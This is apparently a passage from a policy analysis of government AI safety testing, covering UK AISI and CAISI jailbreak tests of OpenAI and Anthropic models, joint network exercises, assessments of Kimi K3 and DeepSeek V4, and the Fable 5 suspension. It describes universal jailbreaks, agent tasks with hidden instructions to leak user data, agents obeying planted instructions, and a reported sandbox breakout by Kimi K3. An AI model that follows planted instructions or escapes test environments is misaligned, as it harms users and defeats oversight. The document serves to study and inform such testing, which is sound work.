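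- People on Gray Swan's platform for attacking AI models made 28,367 attempts, which led to 277 good reports. OpenAI checked 60 examples and concluded that its filter would have blocked 58 and that the other two were marking errors.

None of these teams got good answers past every layer of safeguards, despite extensive testing, but UK AISI did. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards, and CyberScoop quotes a total of more than 9,000 hours for all the attacks on GPT-5. This suggests that without UK AISI, OpenAI would have released GPT-5 without knowing about UK AISI's attack.

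But the comparison doesn't separate UK AISI's skill from its other advantages. It had worked on OpenAI's safeguards for months, could read the filter's reasoning, and didn't have to worry about bans. OpenAI acknowledges that these advantages let UK AISI find failures that would be much harder for real attackers to find. A private company with the same access and time might have done as well. There is also little sign that secret government knowledge made the difference, since for ChatGPT Agent the testers used requests that OpenAI had supplied.

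This weakens the case for impact only if OpenAI would have given a paid tester the same access without UK AISI. If it would instead have relied on the testing it was already paying for, the government's contribution was considerable. Companies may be more willing to show their internal policies and unprotected models to a government than to a contractor, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic addresses this.

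The testers' privileged access also means that the fixes may have prevented little harm. A vulnerability that only someone with inside information could find might have gone unused for years. But attackers improve, and a developer can't count on its internal documents staying secret.

### Whether the fixes held

OpenAI patched the seven attacks on ChatGPT Agent, but at the time nobody outside the company had publicly confirmed that the patches worked. In the system card, OpenAI promised to share the updated system for further testing. UK AISI's later rounds of work were in effect a retest, and OpenAI also measured its filters against a set of UK AISI's jailbreaks.

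According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. This conclusion is the nearest thing to an independent verdict, but it was published by OpenAI, and UK AISI's own post doesn't repeat it. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI retested the one-day fix. Anthropic kept giving the institutes its latest classifiers, so they could have checked the earlier repairs, but it doesn't report what they found.

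### What took 40 times longer

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But one system took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another.

The comparison covers two leading systems, which UK AISI doesn't name, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Testers tried to get each system to answer requests about biological misuse. They got past the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes and the later one's in just over 7 hours, roughly 42 times as long. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well.

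The ratio can mislead because the testers did different work on the two systems. On the earlier system they used a jailbreak that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else had spent inventing it. On the later system they had to invent a new one, which took 7 hours. If they had published it, the next person might also have needed only minutes, so the 7 hours are a poor guide to how long the system would resist an attack that had already spread. Still, it is real progress that the old public jailbreak was no longer enough.

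It also compares only two systems, with one successful attack on each, so it can't give an average for the industry. Davies calls the time taken a "pretty rough metric", and in his other examples it varies widely by system and subject. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. The testers were also getting better, which would make the later system look weaker than it was.

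The result also doesn't show that government testing caused the improvement. UK AISI doesn't say whether one company built both systems, or whether AISI had helped strengthen the later one. It attributes progress in this area to better safety training, extra filters such as Anthropic's, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Government testers, the companies and their contractors all contributed to that last effort. Davies also credits targeted investment by companies. In a public competition that his team ran with Gray Swan, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack, so the improvement probably didn't come from more capable models alone.

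In April 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. This is close to the 2025 figure for biology and far above the 10 minutes that Davies gave for less protected subjects, so strong safeguards may have spread beyond biology. However, the systems and tasks differ too much to measure a trend.

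OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. UK AISI couldn't verify that the final version worked, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. GPT-5.5 went on sale without a government check that the changes had fixed the weakness UK AISI found. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks that its other outside testers had found and verified, but that doesn't show whether it would have blocked UK AISI's.

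## Joint tests of openly available models: the international exercises and Kimi K3

Testers of an open-weight model depend much less on its developer than UK AISI did with GPT-5.5. They can download the parameters, run the model on their own machines, change any setting and repeat a test as often as their budget allows. Several governments can also run the same test on exactly the same model at once and check whether their results match.

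In November 2024 three institutes tried this, and at first their answers differed.

### The network's three exercises

The three belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began that month. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members have reported three joint exercises.

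| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, with advice from other members | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, general questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | All members except the US | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| Published July 2025 | All members except the US | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two more for hacking | Agents, with the fraud and leak tasks in nine languages |

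In the first exercise, each institute gave Meta's Llama model the same school maths problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that their own software had caused the gap. Their programs extracted the model's final answer in different ways and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. If Singapore had tested alone, it would have had little reason to doubt its first score.

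The reading comprehension scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently, not because of bugs. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7. Singapore and the UK used basic instructions. The model scored 77.5 with Singapore's prompt, which included four examples, and 73.3 with the UK's, which included none. All three scores are correct, but the American one is closer to what someone can get out of the model with some effort, which is what matters when testing for a dangerous ability.

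The second exercise tested safeguards rather than ability. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks into languages including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. In Malay, Mandarin and some other languages, models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

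Literal translation worked poorly for building such a test. For example, an English name left in a translated prompt mixes languages and makes the test less effective. Answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which would be impolite, so a grader looking for a flat "no" could misread them. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, cites the exercise's report.

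### What the agent exercise added

In the third exercise, testers gave models tools and let them act. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands, one led by Singapore and one by UK AISI.

In Singapore's strand, each agent received 156 tasks per language. Some were openly criminal, and others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. The larger, closed-weight model behaved acceptably on about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one on about 23%. The failures include incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or using its tools badly. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in some failure of execution.

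Translation was harder than before because the tools were pieces of code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could stop working, and the agent would score lower because of the testers' mistake.

Automatic grading was also less reliable. Two AI models judged the agents' transcripts and disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. But both were stricter than the humans in Mandarin, so testers can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount. The human graders were also an imperfect standard because they sometimes disagreed about what counted as harm.

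UK AISI ran the hacking strand with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They tested two open-weight models on 119 capture-the-flag challenges, varying one setting at a time. Most settings mattered little, which was mildly surprising after the experience of 2024. Changing the prompt or doubling the amount of text the model could read and write barely raised the success rate, and agents that lost a tool usually found a workaround. More randomness in the answers hurt one model but had little effect on the other. The choice of benchmark mattered most. The better model solved about two-thirds of the challenges in one set and a tenth of those in the other.

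This is consistent with the first exercise, because a setting matters a lot when it cuts off an answer or someone has tuned it to the task, and much less when the agent can work around it.

The hacking tasks also had faults. One task description named a file that didn't exist, which spoiled four attempts out of ten. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. More capable models might have worked around many of them, but any institute that used the same tasks would have had the same faults in its tests.

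The United States did not take part in the second and third exercises, but it was still part of the network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) lists it among the attendees at the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. The hacking strand also used CAISI's version of one of the two benchmarks.

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members marked the completion of their first guidance on good practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for independent evaluators and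 covers the choice of benchmarks, comparable settings and scoring, elicitation, logs and debugging. It would have helped the three institutes avoid some confusion in 2024. The members plan to work next on common problems, with particular attention to agents.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

That same July, two of the network's members, UK AISI and CAISI, set out to judge whether a particular Chinese model was dangerous, which none of these exercises had tried to do. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, had released the model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, which CAISI (2026) labels preliminary. They tested the model before anyone could download it, so they did not yet have the freedom that open weights normally give, and they ran only a selection of their tests because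 of the way Kimi K3 was hosted.

They used two tests:

- ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, presents 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The test tracks its progress through several stages, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker likes.
- "The Last Ones" is a cyber range with about 20 machines and an attack route of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, starting with access to the network.

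The institutes compared Kimi K3 with the leading American models and with GLM-5.2, which they considered the best open-weight model for hacking as of June. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the American average on ExploitBench as 76.2%, a figure the NIST page does not give in its text.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
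|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 clearly trails the American models. The 44-point gap is far too large for the choice of 41 tasks to explain, and the cyber range results support the same conclusion.

But Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. This shows that the model can do it, though its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They added that the range is easier than a real network, since it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers deliberately included. Four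 closed models had already completed the attack, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten.

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but the versions on sale have safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and a protected American product would therefore find a smaller gap than the table shows, and might even get more help from Kimi K3.

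The institutes also didn't name the leading American models. This doesn't fit well with a principle their network set out in February. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists, among the points members agreed on, that evaluators should report their methods and choices so that others can replicate the results. Nobody can replicate a comparison with an average of unnamed models. The institutes may have good reasons for withholding the names, such as agreements with the developers, but the assessment doesn't give any.

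The assessment credits the tests to "UK AISI / CAISI" throughout, so readers mostly have to infer which institute did what. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* attributes the analysis of American and Chinese progress over time to CAISI, which had used the same method before. UK AISI probably contributed the cyber range, since it uses similar ranges in its own tests of open-weight models. No published breakdown shows whether both teams ran both tests or each ran one.

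### CAISI's own test of DeepSeek V4

Three months earlier, CAISI had tested another Chinese open-weight model without a partner, and in most respects more thoroughly. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud processors that it controlled. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then used nine benchmarks, two of them not public, in five domains, and committed to the list in advance so that nobody could accuse it of picking favorable results. It also named the American models.

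To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's, so it would solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 solves it half the time.

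CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only about two months old. Both sets of scores could be accurate, because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. The independent test was therefore useful even though DeepSeek hid nothing that a tester needed.

The Kimi K3 assessment places that model on a similar scale for hacking alone, but the estimate is less certain because it relies only on ExploitBench. Time and access could explain most of the difference between the two tests. Still, the number of governments involved is a poor guide to how deep a test went.

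### What a second government adds

A second tester is useful if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two testers has a 40% chance of missing a serious flaw in a model. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

Testers with similar training and similar tools will tend to miss the same things. If m is each tester's chance of missing the flaw and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

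P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

With m = 0.4, this gives 0.16 + 0.24r. At a correlation of 0.5, both testers miss the flaw 28% of the time. At a correlation of 1, their misses always coincide and the figure is 40%, the same as for one tester alone. Once the first tester has missed the flaw, the second catches it 60% of the time if the misses are independent, 30% of the time at a correlation of 0.5, and never at a correlation of 1.

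The network's exercises suggest that the correlation between misses depends on where the mistake lies. Singapore's low maths score came from how one team had set up and read its test, and the other teams exposed the mistake by running the same test. Misses caused by mistakes like this are close to independent, even when teams share methods. The misnamed file in the hacking exercise was part of the task, so every team that used the task had the same problem. Gaps in coverage are worse still, because two institutes that test only hacking will both miss a flaw in the model's biological safeguards, however often they rerun their tests.

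The Kimi K3 assessment looks closer to the second case. Two governments reported one set of results from two hacking tests. If each government ran one test, neither test was checked by the other government. If both ran both tests, they would have caught each other's mistakes, but any fault in the tasks would have affected them both. Using the example's figures, the chance that both miss a flaw is probably closer to 40% than to 16%, and 28% would be a fairly optimistic guess. The lower figure fits the parallel tests of 2024 better, because each institute chose most of its own tasks.

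Institutes could run a small common set of tests to make their results comparable and catch errors in the set-up, and spend the rest of their time on different questions so that they don't share all their blind spots.

A partner can also contribute things the formula leaves out. Native speakers can tell whether a translated prompt makes sense. A second government's signature can make a finding more believable to people who distrust the first. Britain's signature adds some credibility to an American report on a Chinese model, but Britain is a close American ally, so readers in Beijing may not be persuaded.

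### Unlimited testing, no hold over the developer

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after the assessment. Its custom licence lets others run the model on their own machines, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI had said that once the weights were public, it would put Kimi K3 through the same tests as two earlier open-weight models. The release also allowed private testers to start work. In August, a US security firm reported that the model had broken out of a test environment built by UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

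The evidence on an open-weight model can keep growing for years, and outsiders can check a government's results instead of trusting them. This is a considerable advantage over testing a closed model before release.

However, the testers have little influence over what happens next. OpenAI had an agreement with CAISI when it fixed ChatGPT Agent, but UK AISI and CAISI describe no such arrangement with Moonshot. Four days before the weights were due, they announced that Kimi K3's safeguards had not prevented attempted cyber-attacks, and Moonshot still released them. Once people have copies of the weights, Moonshot can't recall them or force anyone to install a safer version. Users can also retrain their copies to remove any safeguards.

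Any impact from such a test is therefore likely to come through what other people do. A company might decide not to build on the model, or a network administrator might make repairs sooner. Timing matters because a warning published before the weights are available gives defenders a few days' head start, while the more thorough test has to wait until attackers have the model too.

### A safety test or a national scoreboard?

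CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, shows why people might regard these tests as a contest between countries. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The report compared cost and adoption as well as security, and it counted how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. Such comparisons were part of CAISI's job under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for it to assess the state of international AI competition. The press treated the report as part of that competition, and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI".

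The worry is that the contest between Washington and Beijing determines what people pay attention to. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), published the day after the joint assessment, argues that the two governments had spent the week disputing whose models the world should use, when the more important news was what a model had done. That week's news included the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

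The best reply is that a test can serve a national purpose and still produce information people need. In its 2025 report, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. Anyone choosing a model for a business would want to know this, even if they object to Lutnick's speech. CAISI has also published results that don't help promote American models. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

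The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is also much more restrained than the 2025 report. It covers only hacking and leaves out costs, censorship and market share. Britain's involvement may have contributed to this restraint, or there may have been no time to cover anything else.

The Kimi K3 evaluation still emphasises competition between countries, since its first finding is that the model performs significantly below the best American models. A government worried about losing its lead would want to know that. Someone worried about cyber-attacks would start by comparing Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, because attackers could already use GLM-5.2 without asking anyone. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and it was about to become free to download.

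## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5: government tests and restricted release

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the simulated attack that UK AISI and CAISI later used on Kimi K3. Anthropic had already announced that it would not release the model to the general public when UK AISI published that result in April 2026. In June the US government restricted two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by requiring a licence before any foreign national could use them. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. Government testers had worked on all three models, so if test results ever decide whether a model is released, they should have done so in these cases.

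### Project Glasswing came before the published results

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the programme as an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said at the time that it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

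Anthropic says it restricted the release because of a "step-change" in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two successors uses the phrase in a passage about the company's internal tests.

UK AISI's published results can't have prompted the restriction, because *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* refers to the announcement of 7 April. UK AISI's private results might have, since it normally reports to a developer before publishing, but it doesn't say when it received the model. Anthropic had enough evidence of its own to justify the decision, however, and doesn't credit UK AISI with any part in it.

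CAISI may also have tested Mythos Preview. Its agreement with Anthropic covered testing before release, and Anthropic said in June that it had done such work with US agencies for nearly two years. But Anthropic reported no US result for this model, so the British result can't be compared with one.

### What UK AISI found

UK AISI first gave Mythos Preview its capture-the-flag challenges. The model succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each of these challenges tests a single skill, whereas "The Last Ones" requires a model to chain 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely.

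Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit. An attacker who paid for more computing might therefore get further than the testers did.

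In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The model finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, according to results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Shah also reports that the model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

"Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos failed to complete it, but UK AISI warned against reading too much into that failure, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the simulation and never properly attempted the industrial ones. The warning was sensible, since treating the failure as a limit on what Mythos could do would have been wrong within about a month.

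UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. By February 2026 the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend, and UK AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

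### What ten attempts can settle

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but models with quite different rates could easily produce the same result. A 95% confidence interval gives the rates that are reasonably compatible with it. If X is the number of successes in ten independent attempts and p is the model's true success rate, the two ends of the interval are the values of p at which:

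P(X ≥ 3) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 7%

P(X ≤ 3) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 65%

Three successes would be surprising if the model's true success rate were below 7% or above 65%. So the April test can't distinguish a model that completes the attack one time in 14 from one that completes it nearly two times in three.

The same calculation for the newer version's six successes gives an interval of about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, a gap of three or more successes between the versions would still occur about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, as its success on "Cooling Tower" suggests, but the counts of three and six are weak evidence for it.

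To estimate a success rate of about 30% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, UK AISI would need roughly 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 81 attempts. At up to 100 million tokens each, that would be expensive. The average number of steps completed gives more information per attempt, because each attempt is scored out of 32 instead of as a yes or a no.

A defender deciding whether to worry learns most of what they need from a model's first genuine success, so for that purpose the exact success rate doesn't matter much. One success proves that the model can carry out the whole attack, and an attacker who can try again doesn't need it to be reliable. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if the true rate were only 7%, at the bottom of the April interval, an attacker would have a 52% chance of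 succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 89% chance in thirty.

The formula assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. This is true in "The Last Ones", a range with no defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. It is often false outside the range, where a company might disconnect the machine and fix the vulnerability. UK AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks, as it later did for Kimi K3, and said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended ones. It planned to build ranges with active monitoring, intrusion detection on individual computers and real-time responses to attacks.

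### Similar abilities, different releases

GPT-5.5 is a useful comparison because OpenAI released it to the public. According to Epoch AI, sceptics of Anthropic's claims pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that its launch caused no cyber catastrophe.

The second half of that argument is weak. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards, including those it had changed after UK AISI attacked them, so we can learn little from its launch about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without any. But the comparison does show that a capability score does little to determine how a company releases a model. The two models had broadly similar hacking ability, and UK AISI had tested both, but Anthropic restricted its model to selected partners while OpenAI relied on safeguards. No rule required either company to choose a particular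 form of release based on a test result.

UK AISI's work on Mythos Preview gave outsiders independent evidence for Anthropic's claims about the model. They needed it because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. The government team found that the model could do things no earlier model had done, and it advised organisations to take basic measures such as prompt security updates, tighter access controls and better logging. If that advice led anyone to repair a network sooner, the test had an effect on defenders, but not on the release, since Anthropic had already restricted the model.

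### Fable 5 goes on sale

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had its hacking safeguards removed.

Fable 5's main protection was a new set of classifiers. When these detected a request about hacking, they passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious. It says it doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

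Both governments had tested these safeguards before the launch. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that UK AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Contractors and participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, had not found one, though the bounty alone took more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic released the model anyway, reasoning that perfect protection is probably impossible and that its other defences would catch an attack before anyone could use it widely.

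The company says in its safety document that outside testers' findings contribute to launch decisions. The company may have strengthened a classifier in response to a government tester's finding, but none of its accounts of the launch describes such a change. Its basic plan, to release a Mythos-level model once the safeguards were ready, dates from April. Although the British finding arrived in time to affect the release, it had no visible effect.

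### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government took Fable 5 off the market because of a weakness that a private company had reported. The events ran as follows:

- **11 June.** Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks out of Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, The Decoder reports.
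- **12 June.** Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and it refused. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, with about 90 minutes to comply. By 10 p.m. both models were offline.
- **26 June.** Lutnick let a group of approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June.** He withdrew the controls on both models, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

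Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction. His letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, anywhere in the world, including foreign employees at its own offices. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Lutnick to say that the order in practice meant shutting off all access, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Read literally, the order would also have kept UK AISI's British staff from testing either model unless Anthropic obtained a licence.

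Lutnick relied on export controls, the laws that restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers. The Commerce Department can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It can also tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The department can send this notice privately to a single company.

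Both were hard to justify. The department had long held that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but not the model's parameters or code. The essay also notes that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to restrict access for foreigners from every country, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

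Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump's executive order on voluntary testing had ruled out mandatory licensing for new models. The letter used a different law to impose a licence requirement on two models that were already on sale.

### What the order rested on

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and that the model had then found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

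After reviewing Amazon's report for two weeks, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the model had also written code to exploit a flaw in one case. Every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in making the finding look minor, but some outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report at Anthropic's request, said that Amazon had used a defender's technique. Other specialists told the government in an open letter that competing models had the same weakness.

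The government says it made its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that another part of the department did that work and mentioned CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). An unnamed US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention.

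For this evaluation, CAISI may have relied on the government's pre-launch tests of Fable 5's safeguards. Or someone may have repeated Amazon's technique between Thursday's warning and Friday's letter, since reproducing a known jailbreak can take much less time than a full evaluation. Or officials may have judged what would follow if Amazon was right, without testing anything. Kessler did not name a test, and the official quoted by Axios did not say whether the tests came before or after the letter.

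No public record links the decision to suspend Fable 5 to a particular government test. The order came about a day after Amazon's warning. Other motives may have contributed. Fortune reports that officials were worried about unauthorised access from China, and the administration had quarrelled with Anthropic before.

The launch went ahead even though UK AISI had been working towards a universal jailbreak, but the model became unavailable after Amazon reported what seems to have been a much narrower weakness. Officials may have known more about Amazon's finding than they have published. On the available evidence, though, who reported a finding, and to whom, mattered more than how serious it was.

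### What ended the suspension

Government testing had a clearer effect on the redeployment. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem and was only making final adjustments. According to the official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the National Security Agency decided that the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. The heads of various agencies then gave their approval one by one. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

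Anthropic doesn't mention a rejected first attempt. It says that it worked closely with the government to train a better classifier, which now blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards.

Anthropic would probably have done something about the weakness anyway, as it did with earlier jailbreaks. The further fixes are harder to explain without the government, because Anthropic believed it had finished, but the testers disagreed and had the power to keep the model offline. In the earlier cases, a developer could read a government's findings and release the model regardless, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. This evidence depends on one anonymous official, who had reason to make the government look rigorous, but it fits what Anthropic says about CAISI's involvement.

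If Anthropic is right that weaker models could already do everything in Amazon's report, then blocking the technique in Fable 5 did little to make anyone safer, because attackers could use those models instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The 99% figure also falls far short of safety assurance, because it covers only one technique and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it is based on. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that the old and new safeguards are both "extraordinarily strong". That makes the suspension harder to understand, because Fable 5 was supposedly too dangerous to leave on sale with the old safeguards. Safeguards can be strong in general and still have a weakness in one place, but nobody had decided how serious a weakness would justify a recall.

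Anthropic has since proposed a way to decide, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique is right, the first two scores would be low. The third might well be high, since asking a model to fix code takes no special skill. The companies would still have to agree on how to weigh the scores against each other, and the government would have to accept their answer.

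### A warning to other developers

The suspension affected companies that were not involved in it. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer launched new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The developer described this as a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable process. The developer was presumably OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 was on hold at the start of July, according to Axios. OpenAI did not know what was happening in the talks between Anthropic and the White House, and was holding daily technical discussions with the government about its own model.

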